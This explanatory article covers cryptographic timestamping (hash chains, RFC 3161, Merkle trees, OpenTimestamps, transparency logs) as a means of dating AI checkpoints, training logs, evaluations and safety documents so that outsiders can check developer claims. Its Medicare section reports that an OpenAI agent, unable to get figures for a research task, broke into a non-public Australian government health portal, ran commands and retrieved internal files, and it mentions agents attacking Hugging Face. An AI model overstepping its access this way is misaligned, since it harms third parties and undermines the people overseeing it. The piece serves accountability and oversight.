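# Establishing when AI model checkpoints, training logs, evaluation results and safety documents were made

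## What needs a date, and why is the developer's own date not enough?

Companies that build large AI models keep saved copies of the model, training logs, test results and safety documents. Many claims about safety depend on when the company made each of these and in what order. For example, a company may claim that it finalized its safety rules before it saw the test results, or that it tested the same model it later released. Outsiders can judge such claims only if they can trust the dates, which usually come from the company itself. Cryptographers worked out decades ago how to date a digital file so that others can check the date, but the use of their methods on AI records is recent and patchy.

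### Four kinds of record

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Some checkpoints also hold the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so that the developer can resume training from that point. A long training run leaves many checkpoints, and the released model is often made by training one of them further. Dating a model therefore means establishing which checkpoint existed on a given day and which one a tester or customer had.

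A *training log* records how a model was trained: the data and their order, the settings, the model's error as training went on, and the crashes and restarts. Its value as evidence depends largely on whether the software wrote it during the run or someone compiled it afterwards. The order of events in the log also matters, because a high test score means much less if the test questions entered the training data before the model took the test.

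An *evaluation record* is the stored evidence of a test, including the model's identity, the tasks, settings, transcripts, scores and time. The date has to fall between the end of the model's training and the decision that the test was meant to inform. For example, if the developer tests for dangerous capabilities a week after release, the results cannot have guided the decision to release the model.

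*Safety documents* include the safety framework (a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards), the system card (the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model) and internal risk assessments. The main thing to establish is whether the text existed before the events it governs. A legal cut-off date, for example, may give the author a reason for *backdating*, which means making a record appear older than it is. *Forward-dating* makes a record appear newer, for instance to present an old test as a recent one.

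### An invented example

The following case is invented. The table lists each event next to the date on the developer's own file.

| Actual date | Event | Date on the file |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The developer finishes checkpoint A | 3 March |
| 10 March | Staff test A on 100 computer break-in tasks; A completes 18 | 10 March |
| 12 March | A manager writes a risk threshold: 20 completed tasks would require extra safeguards | 1 March |
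| 28 March | Further training of A gives checkpoint B | 28 March |
| 2 April | The developer releases B with a report that cites the test of A | 2 April |

The report shows a rule dated 1 March, a test dated 10 March with a score below the limit, and a release three weeks later. Three questions remain, even though everything looks in order.

- *Did the threshold precede the result?* It did not. Somebody who already knows the score can always draw the line just above it.
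- *Was the tested model the released one?* It was not. B might complete 18 tasks or 40, and nobody has looked.
- *Did the developer leave other tests out?* Staff may have run the tasks five times and reported the lowest score. The files above would look the same either way.

A document can carry a date earlier than the day it was written without anyone acting in bad faith. Staff may have agreed on the number 20 in a meeting on 1 March and typed it up only on 12 March, with the date of the meeting at the top. An outsider who has only the file cannot distinguish this from dishonest backdating.

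### Four claims about a file

People who call a record "authentic" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

- *Integrity*: nobody has changed the file since some earlier moment.
- *Origin*: a particular person or organisation made the file, or at least approved it.
- *Existence by a given time*: the file existed at or before a stated moment.
- *Order*: one file existed before another.

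The backdated threshold has integrity, because nobody has changed it since 12 March. Its origin is also genuine, as the developer did write it. Only its date is false, and checks for tampering or forged authorship would not reveal that.

Proof that a file existed by a given date establishes only the latest date it could have been made. If a newspaper printed the threshold on 5 March, the text existed by then, but it could have been a day old or three years old. Showing that a file is *no older* than a certain day requires something in it that nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices. Proof that a file existed by its claimed date rules out backdating, but it does not rule out forward-dating, because an older file would also have existed by that date.

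### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A *hash* is a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the result is always 64 characters long in the usual notation, whether the file holds one word or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter gives an unrelated value. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding two that do is infeasible. Anyone who wrote down the hash of the threshold file on 12 March can calculate it again in June and check whether the file is still the same. This establishes integrity only for someone who has a trustworthy copy of the old hash. If the developer stores the hash beside the file, it can replace both.

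A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret number, the private key, can produce for a given file. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature on the threshold file shows that whoever holds the developer's key approved that exact text, so it supports both origin and integrity. It does not establish when the file was made, because the developer can sign a file today that carries last year's date. If the signing software adds a time, it normally takes that time from the signer's own clock.

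A *commitment* is a published hash that binds its author to a file without revealing the file. Suppose the developer had really written its threshold on 1 March and wanted to keep it from competitors. It could have sent the hash to a regulator that day and shown the file itself in April. The regulator would then calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one it had received. If somebody had changed "20" to "25" in the meantime, the two hashes would differ. The commitment is evidence that the file existed by 1 March because the regulator remembers receiving the hash that day; the mathematics alone doesn't establish the date.

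Hash commitments have two weaknesses. The first is that the regulator could guess the contents of a very short file. If only the number in a sentence is unknown, the regulator can hash the sentence with every number from 1 to 100 and see which hash matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file and revealing it later along with the text. The second weakness is harder to fix. A developer could send separate hashes for thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 40, perhaps to different recipients, and after the test reveal only the file that suits it. A commitment prevents the developer from changing a file it later reveals, but gives no assurance about the files it keeps hidden.

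Hashes can also show which of two files came first without any clock. If the evaluation record contains the hash of the threshold file, the threshold file must have existed before the record was complete. But the developer in the example could run the test on 10 March, write the threshold on 12 March, and then reissue the test record with the threshold file's hash in it. A reader would be right that the threshold file came before the reissued record, but wrong to infer that the developer chose the threshold before running the test.

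### Why the developer's own dates are weak evidence

Every file on a computer has a last-modified date. On Linux and macOS, a user can set it to any day with a one-line command called "touch". The date can also change unintentionally, since copying a checkpoint to another storage system may replace it with the day of the copy.

Databases offer little more protection. The software usually fills a "created at" field from the server's clock, but an administrator can overwrite the value or set the clock back before making the entry. A separate log of changes to the database helps only if the same administrator cannot edit the log too.

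Version-control systems, which keep the history of changes to a set of files, are weaker evidence of dates than they appear. Git, the most widely used, stores two dates with every saved change, one for the author and one for the person who entered it. Both come from the user's own machine by default, and the user can supply different ones. Git does protect the order of changes, because each saved change contains the hash of the one before. Altering an early change therefore gives a new hash to every later one, which anyone with an older copy can detect. But if a developer rewrites the whole history before showing it to anyone, nobody else has an older copy to compare.

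Whoever controls a machine can set the dates it records, so a developer's own dates are all weak evidence. They still have some value, because a false date may conflict with backups, e-mails or a cloud provider's bill for computing time. Investigators expose a good deal of ordinary backdating through such comparisons. Forging a date gets harder with every record that someone else holds. A timestamp authority applies the same principle by signing a submitted hash together with the current time. A recipient who keeps a dated message can provide similar but rougher evidence.

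### A real case: the Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian government and OpenAI got into a dispute, with dates a large part of the complaint. According to OpenAI's statement, largely reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company had asked an experimental internal model in June to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps on the internet by itself. When it had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

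Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal on 18 June, according to the official transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The government had not noticed the intrusion at the time, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the investigation would examine why. The June date therefore seems to have come first from OpenAI's records. OpenAI searched back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That timeline was drawn from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages released by the minister for government services on 23 November. Services Australia also had logs, and on 18 September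 its security staff were still checking them to confirm that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had reported. In principle, the June date can therefore be checked against both organisations' records, though Information Age does not attribute it to a particular log.

Information Age's timeline puts the breach at around 4 to 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June, but its earlier report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, gave the date as 18 June. The dates probably differ because of the time zone, since it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) wrongly gave the date as 18 July and attributed it to Albanese, whose transcript gives June.

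The evidence for the date of the discovery in August is thinner. OpenAI's public statement put it in mid-August. The tabled papers, as Information Age summarised them, show that the company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but not when an employee first saw the activity. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) named 11 August. All three accounts appear to rely on OpenAI's internal records, and OpenAI did not alert the Australian government that month. The discovery date determines how long the company knew and kept silent, which was about four weeks if 12 August is right and longer if somebody had noticed earlier. The date may well be accurate, but OpenAI had an interest in a late one.

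The notification is the best documented of the three events because the message went to a mailbox that OpenAI did not control. It reached a public address at Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and the agency's staff found it the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counted from 18 June to 10 September. If 18 June is the Californian date, that count mixes Californian and Australian dates, and the gap is 83 days when both dates are from the same place. A one-day error hardly matters in this dispute, but elsewhere it could change whether a threshold appears to have been set before a test.

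As with the invented developer's missing tests, OpenAI's published record appeared incomplete. On 16 September, six days after the e-mail, the company published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, and the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. The likely reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that OpenAI's reporting policy has a slower track for cases that affect third parties. OpenAI later added another Australian case, in which a model had extracted non-public database details from a state fire-history service, as described in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer said that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other cases, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but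 avoids full public glare* (2026).

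## How can a file be given a date that its maker cannot later change?

The best-dated event in the Medicare case was an e-mail, because it arrived in a mailbox that OpenAI did not control. Cryptographic timestamping also relies on a witness other than the maker. According to *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992), the owner of a document who wants to show that it existed before some moment must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. The document must contain a reference to an event that nobody could have predicted if the owner wants to show that it was made after some moment.

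A file must have been made by the time other people observed it, which gives an upper bound on its date. If its contents depend on an event that nobody could have predicted, the file can't have been made before that event, which gives a lower bound. One hash included in a document can cover many earlier events. Upper bounds are much easier to get, and most timestamping services provide only those.

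### From a safe-deposit box to linked certificates

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) takes the paper laboratory notebook as its model. The notebook's pages are numbered and sewn in, so tampering leaves marks, and a notary or manager may sign it from time to time. Changes to a digital file leave no such marks, so Haber and Stornetta wanted a stamp that applied to the data itself and that even a dishonest stamping service could not misdate.

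They began with a deliberately naive design, a digital safe-deposit box. The client sends the whole document to a service, which notes the time and keeps a copy. Anyone who later doubts the document can compare it with the copy. The design has four faults:

- The service can read the document, and so can an eavesdropper.
- Long documents, and large files such as checkpoints, are expensive to send and store.
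- The service may note the wrong time, or damage or lose its copy.
- The service can conspire with the client to record a false date.

The client sends only a hash of the file, which keeps the contents private and reduces the amount of data to send and store. A digital signature guards against mistakes by the service. The service adds the date and time to the hash, signs the result and returns it, so the client can immediately check that the hash and the time are correct, and the service doesn't need to keep any records. But neither hashing nor signing prevents collusion, because a dishonest service can sign a false date.

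Haber and Stornetta's first answer to collusion was to link the certificates together. The *n*th client to request a stamp has the identity number IDₙ and submits the hash yₙ. The service returns a signed certificate:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

Here tₙ is the time, and Lₙ is linking information from the request before:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

H is a hash function. Lₙ contains a hash of Lₙ₋₁, which contains a hash of Lₙ₋₂, so each certificate depends on all the requests before it. When the next request arrives, the service also sends the client the new requester's identity.

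Suppose the developer in the invented example stamped its risk threshold in this way on 1 March, and a regulator doubted the date. The regulator would check the signature and then ask the next client for its certificate, which must contain the threshold's hash and the matching link. It could then check as many later or earlier clients' certificates as it liked. The service cannot forward-date a stamp, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. It also cannot insert a document between two old certificates, because other clients already hold them and the links would no longer match.

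The links establish only that a stamp was made between the requests on either side of it, so the scheme works best when the service is busy. It also relies on clients keeping their certificates for years. In a variant, the service links each request to the *k* requests before it, so a challenger needs only one of the next *k* clients to have kept a certificate.

Haber and Stornetta conceded that the service could still commit fraud by preparing an entire fake chain of timestamps, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. They believed this was the only fraud possible.

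### Letting the hash choose the witnesses

Their second scheme needs no central service. The client feeds the hash y into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short input into a long output that looks random, and reads the output as a list of *k* other clients. Each of them signs the hash together with the current time, and the *k* signatures make up the timestamp. The client cannot pick its friends as witnesses because the hash determines the list.

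A forger therefore needs a hash that happens to select only corrupt witnesses. If a share ε of all clients is corrupt and each hash selects *k* witnesses, a given hash does so with probability εᵏ, and the forger can expect to try about 1/εᵏ hashes before finding one. Haber and Stornetta remarked that *k* would not need to be prohibitively large even if 90% of clients were corrupt.

| Witnesses (*k*) | Expected attempts if 90% of clients are corrupt |
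|---|---|
| 10 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 38,000 |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

A laptop can compute 38,000 hashes in a fraction of a second. Computing 6 × 10⁴⁵ hashes would take about 2 × 10²⁰ years at a billion billion hashes per second.

The forger also needs a plausible document behind each hash, which Haber and Stornetta counted as a further obstacle. This would hardly slow down an AI developer, who could get a new hash by changing a random string at the end of a threshold file, or the last digits of a few weights in a checkpoint, and leave the content almost unchanged. The protection therefore has to come from *k*, but collecting 1,000 prompt signatures for every stamp would be difficult. The system could accept replies from only some of the chosen witnesses, but it would then have to choose more of them for the same protection. No value of *k* helps if all the clients would cooperate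 in a forgery, which is a reason to recruit them from outside the industry whose records they are dating.

### How a colluding service could still backdate

*Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just, 1998) showed that linked certificates have a weakness their inventors had missed. The timestamping service and a single client can backdate a document by forking the real chain, without building a long fake one.

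To prepare, the client regularly stamps worthless files. Suppose that the developer did this, and that part of the chain for 1 March reads:

client P (10:00) → developer's worthless file (10:05) → client Q (10:10) → …

On 12 March the developer writes its threshold. The service then issues a certificate containing the threshold's hash and the time 10:05 on 1 March. This is the second certificate to follow directly on P's, so the chain now splits in two after P.

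A regulator who works backward from the threshold reaches P, whose notes list the developer as the next client. That entry was true of the worthless file, and it also fits the forged certificate. To satisfy a regulator who works forward, the service attaches the next genuine request to the forged certificate. The developer and the service can do this without other accomplices and without breaking a hash function. Linking each request to *k* earlier ones does not prevent the fraud, because the developer can stamp *k* worthless files in a row.

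The forgery leaves some traces. The certificate after the forged one is dated 12 March or later, which leaves a gap of at least eleven days between the two. The two branches also repeat the same sequence numbers. According to Just, a challenger could easily miss both traces, because the protocol set no limit on gaps and the repeated numbers only appear when somebody compares certificates from different branches. Even if somebody found both branches, the service could claim that a thief had used its key, and an adjudicator could not tell which branch was genuine.

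Just's first proposed repair is to store the stamps where the service cannot alter them, or to publish them widely, so that a certificate on a secret branch has no place in the public record. The second is to ignore the times in the certificates and compare stamps in pairs, by following the chain from one to the other. In the example, the regulator wants to know whether the threshold came before the test of 10 March. If the developer stamped the test record on that day, the record is on the original branch and the threshold is on the forged one. No path connects the two, so the claimed order fails this check, although comparing the printed times would have confirmed it.

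Comparing two records shows which came first but gives no clock time, and it works only if both went through the same service. It is therefore not enough on its own where a calendar date matters. According to Just, publication is essential for a service that clients do not trust, because the linked scheme was insecure without it.

### RFC 3161, the standard protocol

If the clients do trust the service, the links appear to be unnecessary, as Just also noted. The usual internet standard omits them and relies on a trusted service called a timestamp authority. It is *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161.

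The client's *request* contains a hash and the name of the hash method. It may also include a nonce, a large random number that the client uses only once. The request does not identify the client. The authority should refuse a hash method it knows to be weak, but it must not examine the hash except to check its length.

The authority replies with a *token*. This contains the same hash, the time in Coordinated Universal Time, a unique serial number and a reference to the authority's policy. It also contains the nonce if the request included one, and may include the accuracy of the time. The authority signs all of this with a key that it reserves for timestamps. The client checks that the token contains the right hash, that the nonce matches (which shows that nobody has replayed an old reply) and that the authority's certificate is still valid.

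A token is evidence that somebody had submitted the file's hash by the stated time. It doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents are true.

The accuracy matters when two tokens are close together in time, because their order is clear only if the times differ by more than the two margins of error added together. If one token gives 10:00:00 and another 10:00:01, each accurate to within a second, their order is uncertain because the times differ by less than two seconds. An authority can also set a flag to promise that all its own tokens sort correctly by time.

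RFC 3161 requires time-stamping authorities to use a trustworthy source of time but sets no overall security requirements for them. Clients have to judge from an authority's published policy whether it is good enough. The standard also allows an organisation to run an authority for internal use. A developer running its own authority could produce a valid token with any date, so anyone who receives a token should first find out who held the signing key. How much weight a court would give the token is a separate legal question.

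If the key leaks, the thief can sign tokens with any past date. Adams and colleagues therefore ruled that nobody can trust any token signed with a compromised key, including genuine ones from years before the theft. If an authority only retires a key and records the reason, its earlier tokens remain valid. The standard suggests that the authority could limit the damage from a leak by keeping an audit trail of every token it has issued, which may help to separate genuine tokens from forgeries. The client could also get tokens from two different authorities from the start, so that a single leak is not enough to discredit the date. A developer could easily take this second precaution itself for a safety framework or a released checkpoint.

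### Merkle trees and the newspaper

Publishing hashes widely means that a file's date doesn't depend on one key, but no newspaper would print a line for every file. Bayer and colleagues solved this problem with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into a single hash to print.

Suppose the service receives four files with the hashes a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the *root*, and publishes only that. The owner of the third file keeps the file, the values d and ab, and a note of which side each value goes on. To prove that the file was in the tree, the owner hashes it to get c, hashes c and d together to get cd, and hashes ab and cd together. The result will equal the published root if the file is unchanged, but not if even one letter has changed.

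For N files, a proof needs log₂ N hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of files adds only one hash. A proof for a million files needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, whereas following a linked chain between two trustworthy certificates could take a million steps. Transparency logs, which are append-only public lists of records, use the same structure, as does Sigstore, a software signing service that uses such a log.

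The tree does not establish the order of the files in it. If a developer puts its threshold and its test results into the same daily tree, they get the same date and nothing shows which came first. Bayer and colleagues recommended linear linking where the exact sequence matters, as in a laboratory notebook. They imagined a company linking its own records one after another and sending only the final value to a shared tree.

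Haber and Stornetta put the newspaper idea into practice through a company, Surety. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, the company links the hashes it receives into a chain, using Merkle trees to process many at once, and publishes a weekly summary hash in *The New York Times*. The notices were still appearing in the Sunday edition thirty years after they began, according to BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*.

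The newspaper alone shows only that a file existed by the day the notice was printed, which may be up to a week after the owner submitted it. Any more precise date comes from Surety's own records. The company's claim that nobody can backdate a stamp, "including Surety", is convincing for weeks already in print. It is less convincing for the current week, because there is no published value yet to check the chain against. The method also assumes that the hash function remains sound and that library copies of the newspaper survive, and both assumptions seem safe for a long time. If the client has kept its certificate, the stamp can be checked without Surety's cooperation.

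### Bitcoin and OpenTimestamps

Bitcoin, the digital currency, can serve the same purpose as a newspaper, and it is updated far more often. Computers around the world keep copies of its public ledger of payments. "Miners" compete to add a new block of payments roughly every ten minutes. The header of each block contains a hash of the previous block, the Merkle root of the block's payments and a time. To replace an old block, a forger would have to redo the large amount of computation behind it and every later block.

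OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, uses this ledger to date files. The user's software sends a hash to public servers, which use a Merkle tree to combine the hashes received each second into a single hash. Another server, the calendar, issues a commitment to include that hash in a later Bitcoin transaction. The user has a provisional proof after about a second, but the date takes a few hours to become final. Until then the proof depends on the calendar staying available, so the software uses two calendars by default.

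The finished proof is a list of simple steps, such as "append this value" and "hash the result", that lead from the file to the Merkle root in a block header. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can repeat them. The servers may lose a proof but cannot forge a date, because the date comes from the block. Nesting trees inside other trees keeps the cost down. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reported that Todd used the service to stamp 750 million Internet Archive files. In a single tree of that size, each proof would need 30 hashes.

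The time in a block header is only approximate, because the miner sets it. Szalachowski (2018), in *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps*, pointed out that miners cannot change the order of blocks but can shift their times almost undetected. Wrong times are common. *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018) reports that 13,618 of the 500,000 blocks up to November 2017 carried an earlier time than the block before, about 1,000 of them by more than ten minutes. Often the earlier block's time was the wrong one, because its miner had set it in the future. Todd estimated that a header's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day.

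*Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) proposes a cautious rule for users who want a firmer bound. The user takes the latest time found in N consecutive blocks, starting with the one that holds the hash, and adds two hours to allow for honest errors. The result is too early only if dishonest miners produced all N blocks. Todd put the chance of this at *q* to the power of N, where *q* is the dishonest miners' share of the computing power. If they control half the power and N is ten, the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

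Tom Harding, another participant in the discussion, objected that this covers only miners who find N blocks in a row straight away, when they could also build a rival chain over a longer time. Todd conceded that he had assumed miners would be unwilling to lose money on such an attack. He replied that the false blocks would not fool anyone with an up-to-date copy of the ledger, though an attacker might deceive a verifier by cutting off its connection to the real chain. If dishonest miners hold more than half the mining power, no number of blocks is enough, because they can reject the honest miners' blocks.

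An error of a few hours does not matter when the dispute is between 1 March and 12 March, but it would if a developer claimed to have set a threshold in the morning and run the test that afternoon. OpenTimestamps also does not guarantee order, because a hash submitted later can end up in an earlier block.

Timestamps also don't stop someone from committing to several versions of a file and later revealing only one. Todd gives the example of someone who timestamps two contradictory chat logs and later produces the convenient one. Linking timestamps, using a timestamping authority and publishing in a newspaper all leave the same gap, and free timestamps make it cheap to exploit.

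### Showing that a file is no older than it claims

None of these services prevents someone from giving an old file a later date. Haber and Stornetta's certificates limit both how early and how late the stamping could have happened, but the two acknowledged that the document itself may be much older.

The closing share prices mentioned earlier would work as a lower bound on the date, but a random value is easier to handle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a prototype "beacon" that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value comes with a number, a time, a signature and a hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not alter an old value without detection. The hashes do not prevent someone inside NIST from passing on a value before its release, so users have to trust the institute on that point.

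A public random value proves that something was made after the value was published only if that thing would have come out differently with another value. Suppose a developer wants to present test results from November as new. It copies the beacon value for 10 March to the end of the file and has the file stamped. The file in its present form is no older than 10 March, but the test took place in November.

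For a test, the value could determine which tasks the software selects. But if the pool of tasks is fixed, the developer could have run all of them in November and picked out the matching transcripts in March. It is better if the value also sets the random choices the model makes as it writes its answers, because every transcript then depends on the value. An outsider would still have to re-run at least some tasks to check that the developer had used it. In training, the value could similarly determine the order of the data. Little can be done for an ordinary text, because the wording of a threshold, for example, does not depend on a random number, so an old text would look the same with a new value.

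According to Haber and Stornetta, the problem disappears when stamping is part of making the record. In their example, a telephone switch cannot connect a call without linking information from the previous call. Each call is stamped as it happens, so the links set both an earliest and a latest time for it. Test software could work the same way if each task required a link from the one before and the developer could not run the tasks without it.

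Signatures are easier to date than texts because a signature depends on every bit that is signed. According to NIST's *Draft SP800 102*, a timestamp authority or data supplied by the verifier can give some assurance of when somebody signed. If a regulator sends a random number and the developer signs it together with its own threshold, the signature must be newer than the number, though the threshold may be years older.

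Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues, in *Timed Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, showed why a public ledger alone does not prove when somebody signed. Suppose Alice's bank forbids her to postdate its electronic cheques. She signs one today with next month's date, uses it as collateral at another bank, and places it on the ledger next month. The dates on the ledger and the cheque then match, which hides the early signing. She could not do this if each signature had to include the latest beacon value, because next month's value does not exist yet.

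The paper's solution therefore combines the two bounds. The signer includes a recent public random value in the signature, then records the signature on the ledger within a set delay. The random values come from the ledger itself, and an attacker may be able to predict a few of them, so the lower bound is also approximate. Reading a random value is free, but writing to a public ledger normally requires a fee.

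### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

Hash functions and signature keys do not remain secure forever. RFC 3161 uses MD5 and SHA-1 as example hash functions, and researchers have since found collisions (two files with the same hash) for both. Haber and Stornetta noted in 1991 that timestamps are more vulnerable to this problem than many other uses of cryptography. A broken hash function casts doubt on every timestamp that relied on it, whereas completed bank transfers still stand if someone later breaks the method that protected them.

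The remedy is to stamp the record again with a newer method while the old method is still sound. The 1991 paper contained this idea but recommended stamping the old certificate again, a mistake that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta acknowledged a year later. The correct procedure is to stamp the document and the certificate together.

A renewal should cover both the document and its old certificate, because the certificate contains only the document's old hash. Suppose that a developer stamps a document that sets a threshold of 20 tasks, and later renews only the certificate. Years afterward, somebody finds a way to write a different file with the same old hash, and produces a version with a threshold of 40. The renewed stamp proves that the certificate is old, but the certificate now matches both files. If the developer had stamped the document and certificate together, the new, stronger hash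 would cover the document's text, and the version with 40 would fail the check. The original date would also remain valid, because nobody could yet have forged the old certificate when it was renewed.

The same approach protects signatures. If the developer has a document and its signature timestamped together, and a thief later steals the signing key, the timestamp shows that the signature was made before the theft. Timestamp tokens are also signed, and every signing key has a limited lifetime, so Adams and colleagues advised timestamping the tokens again later.

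Renewal has to happen before the old method fails, and it requires the complete original file. This is trivial for a safety framework. For a checkpoint, the developer must keep all the weights, possibly hundreds of gigabytes, and read them again to calculate the new hash. A developer that deletes an old checkpoint to save space and keeps only its hash and certificate can no longer renew the date properly.

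## How can a series of records be kept so that later changes show?

Separate timestamps for each entry in a training log or set of test results protect the series poorly. A developer could get a timestamp token for every entry and later delete the embarrassing ones, because the remaining tokens would still be valid. The order of two entries is also uncertain if their times lie within the margins of error. Protecting the series requires each record to depend on the ones before it.

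Buldas, Laud and colleagues argued in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* that timestamping can at best establish order. Nothing in a file reveals when it was created. Putting one record's hash into the next fixes the order in which the two were completed, though the text of the later record may have been written first.

### A chain of four log entries

Suppose the developer in the invented example kept a log of the training run that produced checkpoint A. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own text and the previous entry's hash.

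| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 February: training starts on dataset 7 | h₁ = H(text 1) |
| 2 | 17 February: staff add dataset 8, which contains 30 of the break-in tasks | h₂ = H(text 2, h₁) |
| 3 | 24 February: crash; staff restart from the previous day's checkpoint | h₃ = H(text 3, h₂) |
| 4 | 3 March: training ends; staff save checkpoint A | h₄ = H(text 4, h₃) |

This is a *hash chain*, and its latest hash, h₄, is the *head*. The second entry is awkward for the developer, because a test on those tasks means little if the model has already seen 30 of them. In April somebody deletes the words about the tasks from that entry. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the edited entry no longer produces h₂. If the editor also replaces h₂ with the correct new value, the third entry will fail the check instead, because its hash was calculated using the old h₂.

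That is enough to catch an editor who can change only part of the log. But the developer holds the whole chain, so it can falsify the second entry, recalculate h₂, h₃ and h₄ in a fraction of a second, and still have a valid chain. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first two entries alone also form a valid chain.

The developer can make such rewriting detectable by lodging the head with somebody else. If it had sent h₄ to a regulator on 3 March, the regulator would notice that the rewritten chain ended in a different value, even without having seen any of the entries before. A head protects only the entries up to that point. If the regulator held only h₁, the developer could still rewrite everything after 10 February unnoticed. A developer that lodges its head every Friday can therefore rewrite at most a week of records without being detected.

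Long hash chains, like linked certificates, are slow to check. Connecting the first of a million entries to the latest one may require about 32 megabytes of hashes.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log avoids this problem by storing the entries in numbered order at the bottom of a Merkle tree, the tree of hashes described earlier, and adding new entries only at the end. From time to time the operator signs the number of entries together with the current root, producing a *signed head*. Engineers usually call this a "checkpoint", but it is unrelated to the saved model weights of the same name. pkg.go.dev's *Witness* (2025) defines this kind of checkpoint as a signed commitment to the state of a log at a given size.

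An *inclusion proof* shows that a given entry is in the log. It is the same kind of list of neighbouring hashes that ties a file to a published root. For a log of one million records, the list has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log contains all of an older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the developer puts its four training entries into such a log and gives the regulator the root, R₄. It then adds two entries with the hashes e and f. The new root is

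R₆ = H(R₄, H(e, f))

The consistency proof is the single value H(e, f). The regulator hashes its old R₄ together with this value and compares the result with the new signed root. If the developer had edited the second entry in the meantime, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and the developer could not find any value that produces the new root when hashed with R₄. Most other tree sizes require a few more hashes, but the proof is still about as short as an inclusion proof.

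Log positions are good evidence of the order of two entries only if an outside party held a signed head covering the first entry before the second arrived. When two entries arrive between the same two heads, the operator can put them in either order. If the order of a threshold and a test matters, the developer should wait for a signed head that covers the threshold and send it to an outside party before starting the test.

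### Split views and witnesses

An operator that cannot rewrite its log unnoticed might still keep two versions of it. It could show the regulator a version with a threshold of 20 tasks and a large customer a version with a threshold of 40. Both versions would have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so neither reader would notice the difference alone. This is called a *split view*.

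Readers who were shown different versions of the log would notice as soon as they compared signed heads. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* points out that two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots are proof of misbehaviour that anyone can publish. If the numbers of entries differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator will be unable to supply. A missing proof is weaker evidence than two contradictory signed heads, because the operator can blame a technical fault.

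Readers rarely compare heads themselves, so *witnesses* do it for them. A witness stores the last head it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the old head and the new one, and countersigns the new head only if the proof is correct. Readers reject any head without enough countersignatures.

According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to establish that a log only ever grows, but detecting split views, where an operator shows different versions of the log to different parties, takes several. Readers can require signatures from N out of M known witnesses. If they accept 7 out of 15, a dishonest operator can show one version to seven witnesses and another version to seven different ones, without any witness breaking the rules. If they require 8, the two groups must share at least one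 witness, which would have to break the rules by signing both versions. If they require 12, at least nine witnesses would have to sign both.

This arithmetic assumes independent witnesses. In the network that transparency.dev describes, trusted custodians hold 15 small, purpose-built devices called ArmoredWitness, but a single team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for all of them. A reader must also be able to reach an honest witness. The Ethereum article warns that an attacker who controls the reader's internet connection could block all the honest ones, and that a government could order several organisations to comply. Its author prefers a blockchain as the witness for that reason.

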